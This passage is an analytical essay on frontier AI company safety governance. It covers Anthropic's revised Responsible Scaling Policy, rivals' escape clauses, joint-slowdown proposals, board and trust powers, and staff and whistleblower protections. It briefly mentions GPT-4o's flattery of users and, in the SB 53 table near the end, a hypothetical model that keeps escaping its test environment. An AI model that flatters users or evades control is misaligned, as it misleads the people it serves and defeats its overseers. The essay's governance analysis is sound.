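The July revision may matter more. It says that the AI research threshold is not met if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if progress would be dramatically slower without AI. Suppose a shortage of computer chips would have halved progress, but AI tools doubled it again. Overall progress would look normal, and Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed. Anthropic argues that such a trend might well continue without accelerating, and that the threshold is meant to detect runaway self-improvement. But both promises to delay depend on this threshold, so they now apply in fewer cases. In the same revision, Anthropic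 stopped promising a completely unredacted report to all staff with ordinary clearance. It now promises one to at least 200 employees and a lightly redacted version to the rest.

### Why Anthropic changed its policy

Holden Karnofsky led the work on version 3.0. He had helped develop the idea of such policies in 2023, joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025, and began pushing for the change a month later. He wanted the policies to give companies a reason to work urgently on safeguards, to try out practices that governments could later require, and to build agreement about the risks. He writes that their purpose was never to make one company stop while others went on.

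Karnofsky says the old policy did the first of these well when the goal was hard but possible. Anthropic's protections against people who try to trick its models into helping with weapons needed work from many departments with other priorities, and he doubts the company would have built them without a public goal. But the next level of safeguards seemed to require protection against the best-resourced states, and Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of needing it within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to achieve that without slowing development drastically, perhaps for years.

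Karnofsky says that this distorted Anthropic's assessment of risk. If staff concluded that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, the policy would have required a pause that could badly damage the company and, in his view, do little to benefit the public. This put staff under enormous pressure to find that models were below the thresholds or that safeguards were on track. He does not believe that Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions as a result, but he felt the pressure himself.

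This claim is plausible, and an earlier statement by the company partly supports it. One of the old thresholds was the ability to automate the work of a junior researcher. On 10 February, Anthropic (2026) recorded in its log of changes to the policy that its latest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed this threshold, but that it was becoming harder to rule this out with confidence and the judgement was more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced that threshold with a much higher one. Someone who trusts Anthropic could conclude that it replaced a test that had stopped working, while a sceptic could say that it raised the threshold just as its models reached it. The dates fit both explanations, though the year Karnofsky spent on the change suggests that he didn't invent it for that model.

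Karnofsky's other main argument is that a company that paused without compelling evidence of high risk would look alarmist and help its competitors raise money and recruit staff. He expects AI companies to spend a long time in this "grey zone", where they can't show convincingly that a risk is either low or high. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced stronger protections against biological weapons because it could no longer show convincingly that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after a large controlled trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

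He also rejects the comparison with a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides would be better off if both held back, but each gains by going ahead. He believes some companies close behind the leaders would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity. If so, a pause by Anthropic would not encourage them to pause too.

### Criticisms and replies

Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about version 3.0, mainly because it dropped the pause commitment. They thought breaking an explicit promise would have attracted scrutiny from the public and perhaps regulators, while admitting in a report that the risk is too high and then releasing the model anyway would attract less. An actual pause would also have shown that Anthropic took the danger seriously, and might have prompted others to act. They were less worried than some critics because they had always doubted that Anthropic would pause.

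They also fear that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without adding anything like the Risk Reports. Karnofsky replies that no leading company would pause for long even if it had promised to, so little is lost by admitting it. That is a prediction, and a company that had promised to pause might at least do so briefly to avoid embarrassment, which Karnofsky himself relies on to make the new safety goals work.

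A third criticism is that Anthropic has not pressed hard enough for strong regulation, which it ought to do if, as it argues, no company can keep the risk low alone. Williams and Freund thought in March 2026 that its efforts fell short. One reader of Karnofsky's defence had expected the promises to weaken, and was more disappointed by what he saw as a refusal to take responsibility for getting better laws. Karnofsky says the lack of political interest makes him sad but is old news. Anthropic has since asked for much more, including legal powers to block releases.

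Williams and Freund would also have liked Anthropic to make promises that don't depend on what rivals do, such as keeping a minimum number of safety staff or requiring board approval before it releases very capable models. These would be a small burden compared with a pause, and the argument about competition gives no reason to refuse them.

Anthropic still largely assesses its own work, because the policy requires outside review only in narrow circumstances. Karnofsky says that reviewers with the right expertise and no ties to the company are hard to find, and that Anthropic wants regular reviews before the policy requires them. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi writes that METR, an organisation that tests AI models, questioned the methodology of Anthropic's Risk Report but agreed that the risk was low. METR's public criticism of the method is a good sign, though METR worked with Karnofsky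 on the original idea for these policies.

Williams and Freund eventually came to a more positive view. They compare three options for a company that can't get its safeguards ready in time. It could pause and fall behind, keep its promise on paper and use the escape clause, or drop the promise and explain why. The second option would tempt the company to claim that its marginal risk was small. They prefer the third because they consider it more honest. The temptation remains because Anthropic can still use marginal risk to justify a release, but it now has to make the argument openly and get more people to approve it.

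### Similar clauses at other companies

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 still has something like the old escape clause. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may reduce its own requirements. It must first confirm that the risk has changed, publicly announce the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Its safeguards must also remain more protective than the other developer's.

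Google DeepMind's 2025 framework has a vaguer condition, under which the company's adoption of the measures may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones. Meta's framework from the same year defined danger by whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack, so a model that only matched what rivals already offered might not count as dangerous.

OpenAI's conditions are the most demanding of these three, but like the others, they could allow one company's carelessness to lower everybody's standards. Suppose every company blocks 95% of dangerous requests, and then one careless company drops to 70%. A rival that dropped to 75% would still be more protective than the careless company, and could claim that it added little risk because attackers would use the careless company's model anyway. Every other rival could justify weakening its safeguards in the same way.

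Anthropic's new policy mostly works in the opposite direction, starting with weaker commitments and strengthening them if rivals do well. Anthropic also promises to make a significant effort to match a competitor's better safeguard if the cost is similar, though it won't necessarily delay a release to do so. This could raise standards if at least one company adopts better safeguards first.

### What Anthropic says it has given up

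Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, claims that his company has repeatedly accepted commercial losses for safety. If so, competition leaves companies some room for caution. He made the claim on X on 21 October 2026, in reply to Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI, who had criticised Anthropic after its draft AI bill leaked. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei listed nine decisions that he said had cost the company money and made AI safer.

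Amodei mentioned that Anthropic had supported California's AI safety law SB 53, called for the government to be able to block model releases, and backed limits on chip exports to China. He also mentioned restrictions on the use of its models. Anthropic set strict biological filters, held back its Mythos-class models, and refused to sell to companies under Chinese control. His other examples were its dispute with the US Department of War in February 2026, its long public reports on risk, and its recent contribution of 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund.

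Anthropic had its Mythos models in February 2026 but did not make them generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards against cyberattacks. Until then, only a small group of partners could use them, for cyber defence. Amodei believes that Anthropic probably gave up much of a lead of several months, and that many companies secured their systems during the delay.

In April, thezvi noted in *AI #165* that members of an online forum had gained access to Mythos despite the restriction. Nor could the restriction keep such a tool from attackers indefinitely. By October, Anthropic was saying that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting security flaws. If attackers were going to have such a tool by October whatever Anthropic did, holding Mythos back cut the time they had it before October from eight months to four and gave defenders a four-month start.

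That is a real benefit even though rivals carried on, which suggests the second premise of the argument for carrying on is less decisive than it sounds. But the benefit depended on Anthropic's lead, and a company whose rivals had already released an equally capable model would have gained much less by waiting.

The Responsible Scaling Policy apparently did not require this delay, Anthropic's most expensive act of restraint on the list. Version 3.0 has no threshold for cyberattacks, and Williams and Freund note that Anthropic removed its earlier references to them. If the company made the decision outside its formal rules, that supports Karnofsky's view that a company with committed staff will act without a binding promise. It also means that outsiders had no rule they could use to predict the delay, or to object if it had been shorter.

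Amodei's list is the company's own account, and he wrote it to answer a critic. He gives no figure for the lost sales, and acknowledges that people could find ulterior motives for each decision. For example, limits on chip exports hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors, although Amodei says they have caused trouble with industry partners it depends on. A restricted release also suits a company that is short of computing power. thezvi accepts that the nine decisions were costly, but thinks other legitimate considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them.

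Calvin had made his own list of nine items that pointed the other way. It included deals for $500 billion of computing power, heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research, and version 3.0 of the policy. Amodei called the first four items ordinary business, defended the policy as necessary for flexibility, and accepted that Anthropic could have handled three others better. The two lists are broadly compatible, since a company that thinks it must be at the front to influence its rivals will spend heavily to stay there and also make some sacrifices for safety. The lists can't show whether the influence is worth the extra speed.

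None of Amodei's nine examples is mainly about preventing harm to an individual user. That may be partly because he was answering a critic concerned with catastrophic risks. Still, he chose to emphasise the costs of addressing global risks, which lawsuits give a company little reason to prevent.

A further delay came in November, when Anthropic postponed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks and moved more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. Six weeks is significant when, as he says, only a few months often separate the leading American companies. HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* (2026) reported that the newly listed company's shares were up 8%, so investors did not obviously react badly to the delay, though a share price can rise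 for many reasons.

### Proposals for joint limits

Companies could avoid much of this problem by slowing down together. In the invented example with independent risks, the total risk falls from 9.6% to 7.8% if one developer withdraws, and to 4.9% if all five stay but each halves its risk to 1%.

Amodei proposed a joint slowdown in September 2026. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto describes the plan as having three stages. Companies would first let independent evaluators work inside them, which Anthropic committed to doing. Developers in the United States and other democracies would then coordinate, followed eventually by some international coordination that included China.

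One company can start the first stage without any action from its rivals, and Sam Altman soon said that OpenAI would do the same. Evaluators could also make the second stage easier, because a company is more likely to slow down if somebody can check that its rivals are slowing down too. However, the racing model suggests that evaluators' findings could intensify the race if they revealed how close the competitors were. The companies would need to learn about one another's safeguards without learning too much about their capabilities.

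The second stage requires rivals to agree on a limit and keep to it even when they could gain by cheating. Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support for the proposal, but their support falls well short of an agreement on how fast to go. Competition law may restrict what companies can agree. The third stage needs governments, and the two that matter most, the United States and China, were not keen. President Trump rejected a slowdown, and China's *Global Times* described the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance.

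*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published at the end of November, shifted the emphasis to legislation. Mathur lists five principles: compulsory risk assessments, independent testing, evaluators inside companies, limits on AI that improves itself, and measures to control the pace of development. Regulators could block the training of a model as well as its release. Such a law would require rivals to comply whether or not they agreed with it, so a careful company would no longer lose ground to domestic competitors, though it could still lose ground to foreign ones. Amodei puts the gap between American and Chinese models at six to twelve months, which limits how long American companies could slow down before they lost their lead.

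The effect of one developer refusing to join the agreement depends on how the risks combine. If the risks are independent, and four of the five developers halve theirs while the fifth stays at 2%, the total is 5.9%, so the agreement still achieves most of its benefit. But if attackers choose the model with the weakest safeguards, and the reckless developer with a 10% risk refuses to join, the total stays at 10%.

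## Who has authority inside the company

An agreement between companies to slow down would work only if somebody inside each company could delay a model and wanted to. Whether they want to depends partly on their job. Suppose a month's delay would cost a company $200 million in sales and prevent $300 million of expected harm to the public. A product manager whose bonus depends on launching by June has a reason to go ahead, while a safety manager who takes the blame for every accident has a reason to wait, even if the delay would prevent only $3 million of harm. Even if the two agreed on every number, the decision would depend on which of them had the final say.

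The voting rule also matters. In another invented example, three people review each model. Each reviewer has a 30% chance of objecting to a dangerous model and a 10% chance of objecting to a harmless one.

| Objections needed to stop a release | Chance of stopping a dangerous model | Chance of stopping a harmless model |
|---|---|---|
| One | 66% | 27% |
| Two | 22% | 3% |
| Three | 3% | 0.1% |

These figures assume that the reviewers judge independently. If all three rely on the same manager's summary, they may be little better than one reviewer. The same problem arises if safety staff report to the head of product, who can then decide which of their worries reach the board.

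Whoever sets the schedule also has some power over safety. In July 2024 *The Washington Post* reported that OpenAI staff had about a week to finish safety tests of GPT-4o, and that the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. OpenAI denied cutting corners, but admitted that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

### Separate teams for present and future risks

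Large developers usually separate the staff who deal with misuse of current products from those who study future systems. In 2023 OpenAI had a Safety Systems team for models already in use, a Preparedness team for dangerous abilities in the next ones, and a Superalignment team for AI much smarter than people. Anthropic has a Safeguards team that looks for misuse of Claude and a separate Alignment Science team. The two kinds of work require different skills, and a separate team is less likely to have to drop long-term research whenever a product has an urgent problem.

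But some risks belong to neither kind of team. GPT-4o's flattery was not misuse, because the users were doing nothing wrong, nor was it a dangerous ability of a future system. OpenAI had researchers studying emotional reliance on chatbots, but apparently nobody had the job of turning their concern into a test that could delay a launch. Slow global harms such as job loss are even easier to leave out. A company may employ economists to study them, but their research does not delay releases. The company could make a senior manager responsible for every risk that no team owns, though this would achieve little unless the manager also had staff and a say over releases.

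Responsible-AI teams mostly work on problems in current products, such as bias and loss of privacy. For *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality* (2021), Bogdana Rakova and colleagues interviewed 26 practitioners about how their companies organised this work and what they would change. The practitioners described unclear accountability, poorly informed trade-offs with product performance, and incentives that conflicted with their work. Companies often acted only in response to outside pressure.

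*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), by Sanna Ali, Angèle Christin and colleagues, found similar problems in interviews with technology workers responsible for ethics. These workers struggled to get attention in companies organised around product launches. Their goals were hard to express in the numbers companies used to judge success, and they lost contacts and knowledge when managers reorganised their teams. People who raised concerns often did so at personal risk.

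Both studies rely on what a small number of people said about their own jobs, and people who find the work frustrating may be more willing to talk about it. The studies also predate the chatbot lawsuits, which may have given such teams a stronger argument. Even so, they count against the idea that companies automatically favour local harms, because the people who worked on harms to current users also felt they had little power when their concerns conflicted with a launch.

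### OpenAI's safety bodies

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, the senior staff who review test results, can only advise, and the chief executive makes the final decision. OpenAI's published reports on its models record some of the group's judgements, such as its February 2025 rating of the company's deep research tool as a medium risk. The reports would not necessarily show a disagreement between the group and the chief executive.

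The Safety and Security Committee has more power. Altman was a member when the board set it up in May 2024, but he left that September. It then became an independent committee with the power to delay releases, led by Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. Kolter told the Associated Press in November 2025 that the committee could request delays until the company had taken certain precautions, but declined to say whether it had ever stopped a release. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra doesn't show whether the committee insisted on it.

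The committee owes part of its authority to two state governments. A nonprofit originally controlled OpenAI's business, and OpenAI planned to end that control so that it could raise money more easily. California's and Delaware's attorneys general could challenge the plan because they oversee charities. Understanding AI's *There may only be two people who can stop OpenAI's for-profit pivot* argued that they almost certainly had standing to sue, whereas a judge might find that Elon Musk, who was already suing, did not. OpenAI changed the plan. In October 2025 the business became a public benefit corporation, a company that must pursue a stated public mission as well as profit, and the attorneys general agreed not to oppose the change on several conditions:

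- The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the company's directors and can remove them.
- On safety and security, the directors may consider only the company's mission, and not the interests of shareholders.
- The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation. It can require precautions, up to halting a release, even if OpenAI's own danger thresholds would allow the model out.
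- The committee's chair sits on the Foundation's board but not the company's. He can attend the company's board meetings and see the safety information its directors receive.
- The company must give advance notice of major changes to how it is run.
- Under California's agreement, OpenAI must also continue to reduce risks to teenagers.

The second condition answers part of an earlier objection. *OpenAI Must Remain Accountable to the Public and its Charitable Purpose* (Dorff and Whitmer, 2025) pointed out that Delaware law lets the board of a public benefit corporation choose profit over its purpose, even if a nonprofit picked the directors. It called for OpenAI's charter to put the mission first in every decision. The charter does so for safety and security issues, according to CNA's *What is a public benefit corporation, the Anthropic legal structure?* (2026).

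A lot therefore depends on what counts as a safety issue. A model's ability to help build a weapon clearly does. But if a chatbot slowly makes lonely users more dependent on it, the directors might treat this as a product quality issue and weigh it against profit. The Foundation's independence was also limited at first, because nearly all its directors sat on the company's board.

Staff may not see any one of these bodies as solely responsible. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni protested OpenAI's October 2026 dismissal of three safety researchers. They addressed the protest to the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and a third body, the Mission Advisory Council, and wrote that all three were responsible for overseeing safety at the company.

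### Anthropic's safety bodies

Anthropic's founders believed the company could lead on safety only if it also led in technology and sales, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). They therefore made it a public benefit corporation from the start, with ordinary investors and a trust to protect the mission.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer oversees compliance with its Responsible Scaling Policy. The company gave the job to Jared Kaplan, one of its co-founders, in October 2024. He and the chief executive must approve each Risk Report. Under the rules at the time, they were also responsible for the decision in May 2025 to introduce stronger protections against biological weapons. A co-founder is harder for other managers to ignore than an ordinary employee, but he also has a large financial interest in the company's success.

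The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust have to approve the report only if it relies heavily on marginal risk. The policy does not require the board to approve even the release of a very capable model. According to Williams and Freund, an outside reviewer checks once a year whether Anthropic has followed its main procedures, which is different from checking whether its models are safe enough.

The members of the board's safety and risk committee are Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, according to Reuters in The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026). Neither is an AI safety researcher, although Narasimhan has experience of holding products back until trials are finished.

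The trust has five trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic. In 2023 a company spokesperson told TheWrap that the trust could not remove the chief executive or any other employee (*After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*). According to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, the trust still cannot do so, but it can elect and remove directors. It has appointed several, including Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings in 2025.

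Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the prospectus for its stock market listing, describes the trust as generally electing a majority of the board, or four of the seven directors. According to Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, the trust chooses three directors and nominates a fourth, but nobody can appoint or remove the fourth without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are likely to control. The Standard reports that Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario Amodei's sister, will sit on that committee. If this account is right, the trust could not replace the fourth director, who holds the deciding vote, against the founders' wishes, so it might not be able to assemble a majority to dismiss Dario Amodei.

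The founders and employees may also be able to overrule the trust if they act together, according to thezvi's reading of the prospectus in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. The employees' votes come from special shares, which they receive almost entirely in proportion to the stock they have pledged to charity. Because those employees have given up some of their financial interest in the company, they might be more willing to accept a costly delay, but they might also want their charities to receive as much money as possible.

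| Body | Power | Known use |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Safety Advisory Group | Advises | Rates how dangerous models are |
| OpenAI: chief executive | Decides on releases | Routine |
| OpenAI: Safety and Security Committee | Can block a release | None confirmed |
| OpenAI: Foundation | Appoints and removes directors | Its previous board dismissed Altman in 2023 |
| Anthropic: Responsible Scaling Officer | Can refuse to approve any Risk Report | Stronger protections in May 2025, with the chief executive |
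| Anthropic: board | Can refuse to approve some Risk Reports, and can dismiss the chief executive | None known against a release |
| Anthropic: Long-Term Benefit Trust | Can refuse to approve some Risk Reports, and elects directors | Has appointed directors |

OpenAI's committee has the clearest power to stop a particular model. Anthropic's board and trust could refuse to approve an argument about risk, but the model might already be on sale by then.

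### The dismissal of Sam Altman

OpenAI's board used its strongest power on 17 November 2023, when it dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. The directors had no legal duty to increase profits. Time's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* notes that Altman had helped design that structure to protect the company from commercial pressure. He was back as chief executive five days later, after pressure from Microsoft, venture capitalists and hundreds of staff who threatened to leave. Of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him, only Adam D'Angelo kept his seat.

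The board could dismiss Altman, but it couldn't run the company without its staff and main investor. Many employees had a financial reason to want him back, because they held shares in the company, which was worth more than $80 billion, and his departure seemed likely to damage it. The directors also explained very little in public, which made it hard for anyone to take their side. A board that published strong evidence of danger might have had more support.

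Accounts also differ on whether the dismissal was about safety at all. According to a summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the law firm that reviewed the dismissal concluded that it resulted from a breakdown in trust and not from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. But Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, says that Altman repeatedly gave the board inaccurate information about the company's safety procedures. For example, Keach Hagey reported in *The Wall Street Journal* in 2025 that Altman had told the board that a joint safety panel with Microsoft had approved three changes to GPT-4. When Toner asked for proof, she found that the panel had approved only one. Fortune (2026) reports that former directors have since testified that Altman misled them.

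If those accounts are accurate, the board's power to block a release was weaker than it appeared, because the directors might not have known when a release needed blocking. The 2025 conditions partly address this by giving the committee's chair the same safety information as the company's directors, though he still depends on the company to gather it.

Anthropic's investors and customers asked its chief lawyer, Brian Israel, whether a similar crisis could happen there, and he assured them that it could not. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had talked to Anthropic while it was designing the trust, told TheWrap that she thought it could. A trust that could never cause such a crisis might also be unable to stop a chief executive determined to release a dangerous model.

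There is little experience elsewhere to draw on. Fortune counts only three companies that have ever let people charged with protecting a mission overrule investors: OpenAI, Anthropic and one that failed spectacularly. It discusses a paper on them by Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School. Fried argues that OpenAI's restructuring did not solve the underlying problem.

### The promise of computing power

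Safety researchers also need computing power to run experiments, and managers can refuse it without openly rejecting the research. In July 2023 OpenAI promised its new Superalignment team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over the next four years. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and the researcher Jan Leike led the team.

Both left in May 2024, and OpenAI broke up the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman replied that the company had a lot more to do. A few days later the journalist Jeremy Kahn reported, citing about half a dozen unnamed sources, that the team had never received anything close to 20%, and that managers had repeatedly refused its requests.

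The promise was also ambiguous. If OpenAI had 100 units of computing power in July 2023, the team might have expected to use 20 units throughout the four years, or the equivalent of 20 units for one year, which is only 5 units at a time when spread over four. Because the promise covered only the computing power OpenAI had "so far", OpenAI could also have kept it while the team's share shrank rapidly. If OpenAI's total tripled every year, a constant 20 units would fall to less than 7% of the total after one year and less than 1% after three.

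The sources were mostly people close to a team that had lost an argument, and OpenAI has published no figures that would settle the matter. But Leike's public statement supports the main point. A more useful promise would have specified a share of each year's total, let the team's leaders decide how to use it, and required someone outside management to publish the result.

### What a stock market listing changes

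Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that it was the first frontier AI company to list and was valued at about $2 trillion that day.

Anthropic's seven co-founders jointly hold one special share with 50.1% of the votes on general matters. New shareholders therefore can't put pressure on the company by threatening to vote out the directors, as often happens at listed companies. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports that the founders decide by majority how to use the share, so any four can outvote all other shareholders combined. The arrangement lasts until about three years after the number of founders at the company falls below three, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026).

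The share price can still influence the people in charge. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists Dario Amodei as holding about 245 million shares. At the offer price of $83, they were worth about $20 billion. If a delayed model cut the price by 5%, he would lose about $1 billion on paper. The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, so his personal loss would be nearer $200 million, leaving him with almost $4 billion.

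Ordinary employees may feel such a fall more. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that they could sell up to 10% of their shares from the first day, while most existing shareholders had to wait up to 180 days to sell the rest. A costly safety decision during that time could reduce the value of shares that staff were hoping to sell. OpenAI's experience in 2023 suggests that a board can't ignore what staff want, and staff may want a high share price as well as a safe model.

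Anthropic has also committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, with $69.8 billion due within a year. Many of the contracts can't be cancelled, so postponing training a model would not reduce the bill. Third-quarter revenue was about $17 billion, or $68 billion a year at the same rate. But Anthropic had $132 billion in cash and short-term investments before the listing, so it could afford a delay of some months.

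### Who can enforce the mission

Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that its mission may lead it to delay or abandon profitable opportunities. As a public benefit corporation, it has to balance shareholders' financial interests, its mission and the interests of people its conduct affects. CNA reports that the law protects the directors from liability if they make an informed, disinterested decision after considering all three. This would protect directors who delayed a model for safety reasons as well as directors who considered the danger carefully and then chose the profit.

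The prospectus covers both kinds of risk. The Los Angeles Times highlights the warning that advanced AI could threaten human existence, and The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026) points to passages on mental health and on harm to children. thezvi thinks Anthropic mentioned existential risk too briefly and played down what it would sacrifice for safety. The prospectus is weak evidence of how Anthropic weighs these harms, because companies list risks in such documents partly to protect themselves if investors later sue.

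Only shareholders can sue the board for neglecting the public mission, and they must hold 2% of the stock or $2 million worth, alone or as a group. At the offer price, $2 million was about 24,000 shares, so a few wealthy investors who worried about AI could easily qualify. They might still lose, since courts have decided very few such cases. The chatbot's patient could sue over his own injury, but neither he nor the potential victims of a biological attack could sue Anthropic for neglecting its mission unless they bought enough shares. The law requires a report on the mission at least every two years but does not require an independent audit.

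On the day of the listing, Amodei promised to take as long as necessary to make sure Anthropic's systems were safe and under human control, whatever the business or political pressure (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). thezvi had concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic would not slow down unless the whole industry did. Later that month, Anthropic postponed its next training run, which suggests that it will sometimes accept a short delay on its own. A much longer delay would be a harder test, and only the directors, the trust and his fellow founders could hold Amodei to his promise.

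### Independent internal audit

Banks and other large companies often employ internal auditors, who check whether the company's controls work and report to the board instead of the chief executive. In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2024), Jonas Schuett argues that AI companies should do the same. Auditors could find safety procedures that don't work, give directors a more accurate picture of the risks, and offer staff somewhere to take concerns. At OpenAI, an auditor could have checked whether the panel with Microsoft had approved all three changes to GPT-4, or reported every quarter how much computing power the Superalignment team had received.

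Schuett accepts that audits slow down work, that senior managers can gain influence over the auditors, and that the benefits depend on how well the auditors spot problems. People who understand both auditing and advanced AI are probably scarce, and the company would be paying them. Outside reviewers are less dependent on management, but they usually know less about how a company works from day to day.

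Auditors also cannot stop a release unless the board acts on what they find. They check a company's conduct against its own rules, so they may miss a danger that the rules leave out. An auditor who checked the GPT-4o update against OpenAI's launch process, which had no test for sycophancy, might well have approved it.

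## What staff can do when they disagree

Employees who think a model is dangerous can argue their case inside the company, refuse a task, report the problem to an authority, sign a public letter or resign.

| Option | Cost to the employee | What it can change | Risks it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argue inside | Little at first, later perhaps goodwill and promotion | A test, a safeguard or a release date | Either kind, if a manager can fix the problem |
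| Refuse a task | Reassignment, a poor review or dismissal | One project, if few others can do the work | Harm from a particular piece of work |
| Report to an authority | Stress, suspicion and possibly dismissal | Whether the company obeys the law | Either kind, if the employee can document a breach |
| Sign a public letter | Little in a large group, more in a small one | Public debate, and what colleagues feel able to say | Global risks that no company can fix alone |
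| Resign | Salary, future shares and access to information | Public attention, and the company's ability to recruit | Disagreement about the company's whole direction |

An employee's options depend largely on whether they can point to a specific breach. Suppose a tester learns that her company released a model without a test that its published rules require. She can document the rule, the release date and the missing result, and an investigator can check all three. A colleague who believes that the whole industry is moving too fast has nothing to report, because his concern is a forecast and his employer may have broken no rule. He can argue, sign a letter or resign, but his employer can answer that stopping alone would hardly lower the total risk.

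Breaches can involve global or local risks. A missing test, for example, might concern biological weapons, which are a global risk. But local harm may also occur without any rule being broken, as when a chatbot makes a lonely user more dependent on it.

Refusing a task works best when the employee is hard to replace. If any of twenty engineers could do the job, one refusal might delay it by a day. If only two could do it and both refuse, their manager has to negotiate.

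### Shares, secrecy and loyalty

AI companies pay staff partly in shares, which employees usually earn gradually over several years. For example, an engineer might already own $4 million of shares and be due to earn another $2 million over the next two years. She would give up the $2 million if she resigned today, but would lose only $300,000 on paper if she stayed and successfully argued for a delay that cut the share price by 5%. Her shares therefore discourage her much more from resigning than from arguing.

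Staff at a private company can usually sell shares only when the company arranges a sale, which gives the company some power even over people who have left. After a stock market listing and any waiting period, they can sell when they like. Anthropic's listing may therefore make its staff more independent in the long run, although they now also have a share price to worry about.

OpenAI once used shares to discourage criticism from former staff. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in *Vox* that people leaving the company had to promise never to criticise it, or risk losing shares that had already vested. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had recently resigned, refused to sign the agreement and said the shares made up about 85% of his family's wealth. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that the company had never taken back anyone's vested shares and that the clause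 embarrassed him. Within days the company dropped the clause and released most former staff from their promises.

In June 2024, Kokotajlo and others published an open letter called "Right to Warn". According to Techopedia's *OpenAI Defends its Safeguards and Safety Record*, the signatories included seven former and four current OpenAI employees. OODA Loop's *How calls for AI safety could wind up helping heavyweights like OpenAI* (2024) adds one current and one former researcher at Google DeepMind, and notes that current OpenAI staff signed anonymously because they feared reprisals. They asked AI companies to:

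- stop using agreements that forbid criticism;
- let staff raise concerns with the board anonymously;
- support a culture of open criticism;
- let staff warn the public without the threat of dismissal or a lawsuit.

OpenAI told Techopedia that it agreed rigorous debate was crucial and that it had spent more than six months on safety work before releasing GPT-4. The last request is the hardest for a company to accept, because some secrets, such as how to get around a model's safeguards, protect the public as well as profits, and an employee can misjudge which are safe to reveal.

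Many staff also feel loyal to their colleagues. Three researchers whom OpenAI had just dismissed wrote to the company in October 2026 that they were "immensely proud" to have worked there. This attachment can make people argue harder inside a company, but it also makes leaving or publicly criticising the company more painful.

### What whistleblower law protects

California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports a suspected breach of the law to a government agency or a manager, or who refuses to take part in illegal activity. It doesn't help an employee who thinks a legal project could kill people.

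SB 53, the state's AI safety law of September 2025, partly fills this gap. A concern about a lawful but dangerous practice can qualify for protection, but only under several conditions, which FindLaw sets out in its copy of the law:

- The employee's job must include assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, such as a model that escapes control and injures someone.
- The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety.
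- The danger must come from what the law calls a catastrophic risk. This covers only very large harms from a single incident, and only if the AI gives expert help with certain weapons, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without human oversight, or evades control.
- The employee must tell the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague in a similar role who has the authority to investigate.

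The entries below apply these conditions to four concerns. They are a rough guide, since courts have yet to settle much of the wording.

| Concern | Does the law protect an employee who reports it? |
|---|---|
| A large developer skipped a test that its published safety framework requires | Probably, whatever the employee's job, because SB 53 makes such a breach illegal |
| A powerful model keeps escaping its test environment, and managers carry on training it | Possibly, for safety staff, if the danger is specific and large enough |
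| A chatbot worsens many users' illnesses in separate cases | Only if the company is breaking some other law |
| The whole industry is moving too fast | Almost certainly not |

The law therefore helps staff hold a company to its own safety rules, but they have less to report if the company has promised less. Like OpenAI's criteria for tracked categories, the law covers sudden catastrophes much better than scattered harm to individual users.

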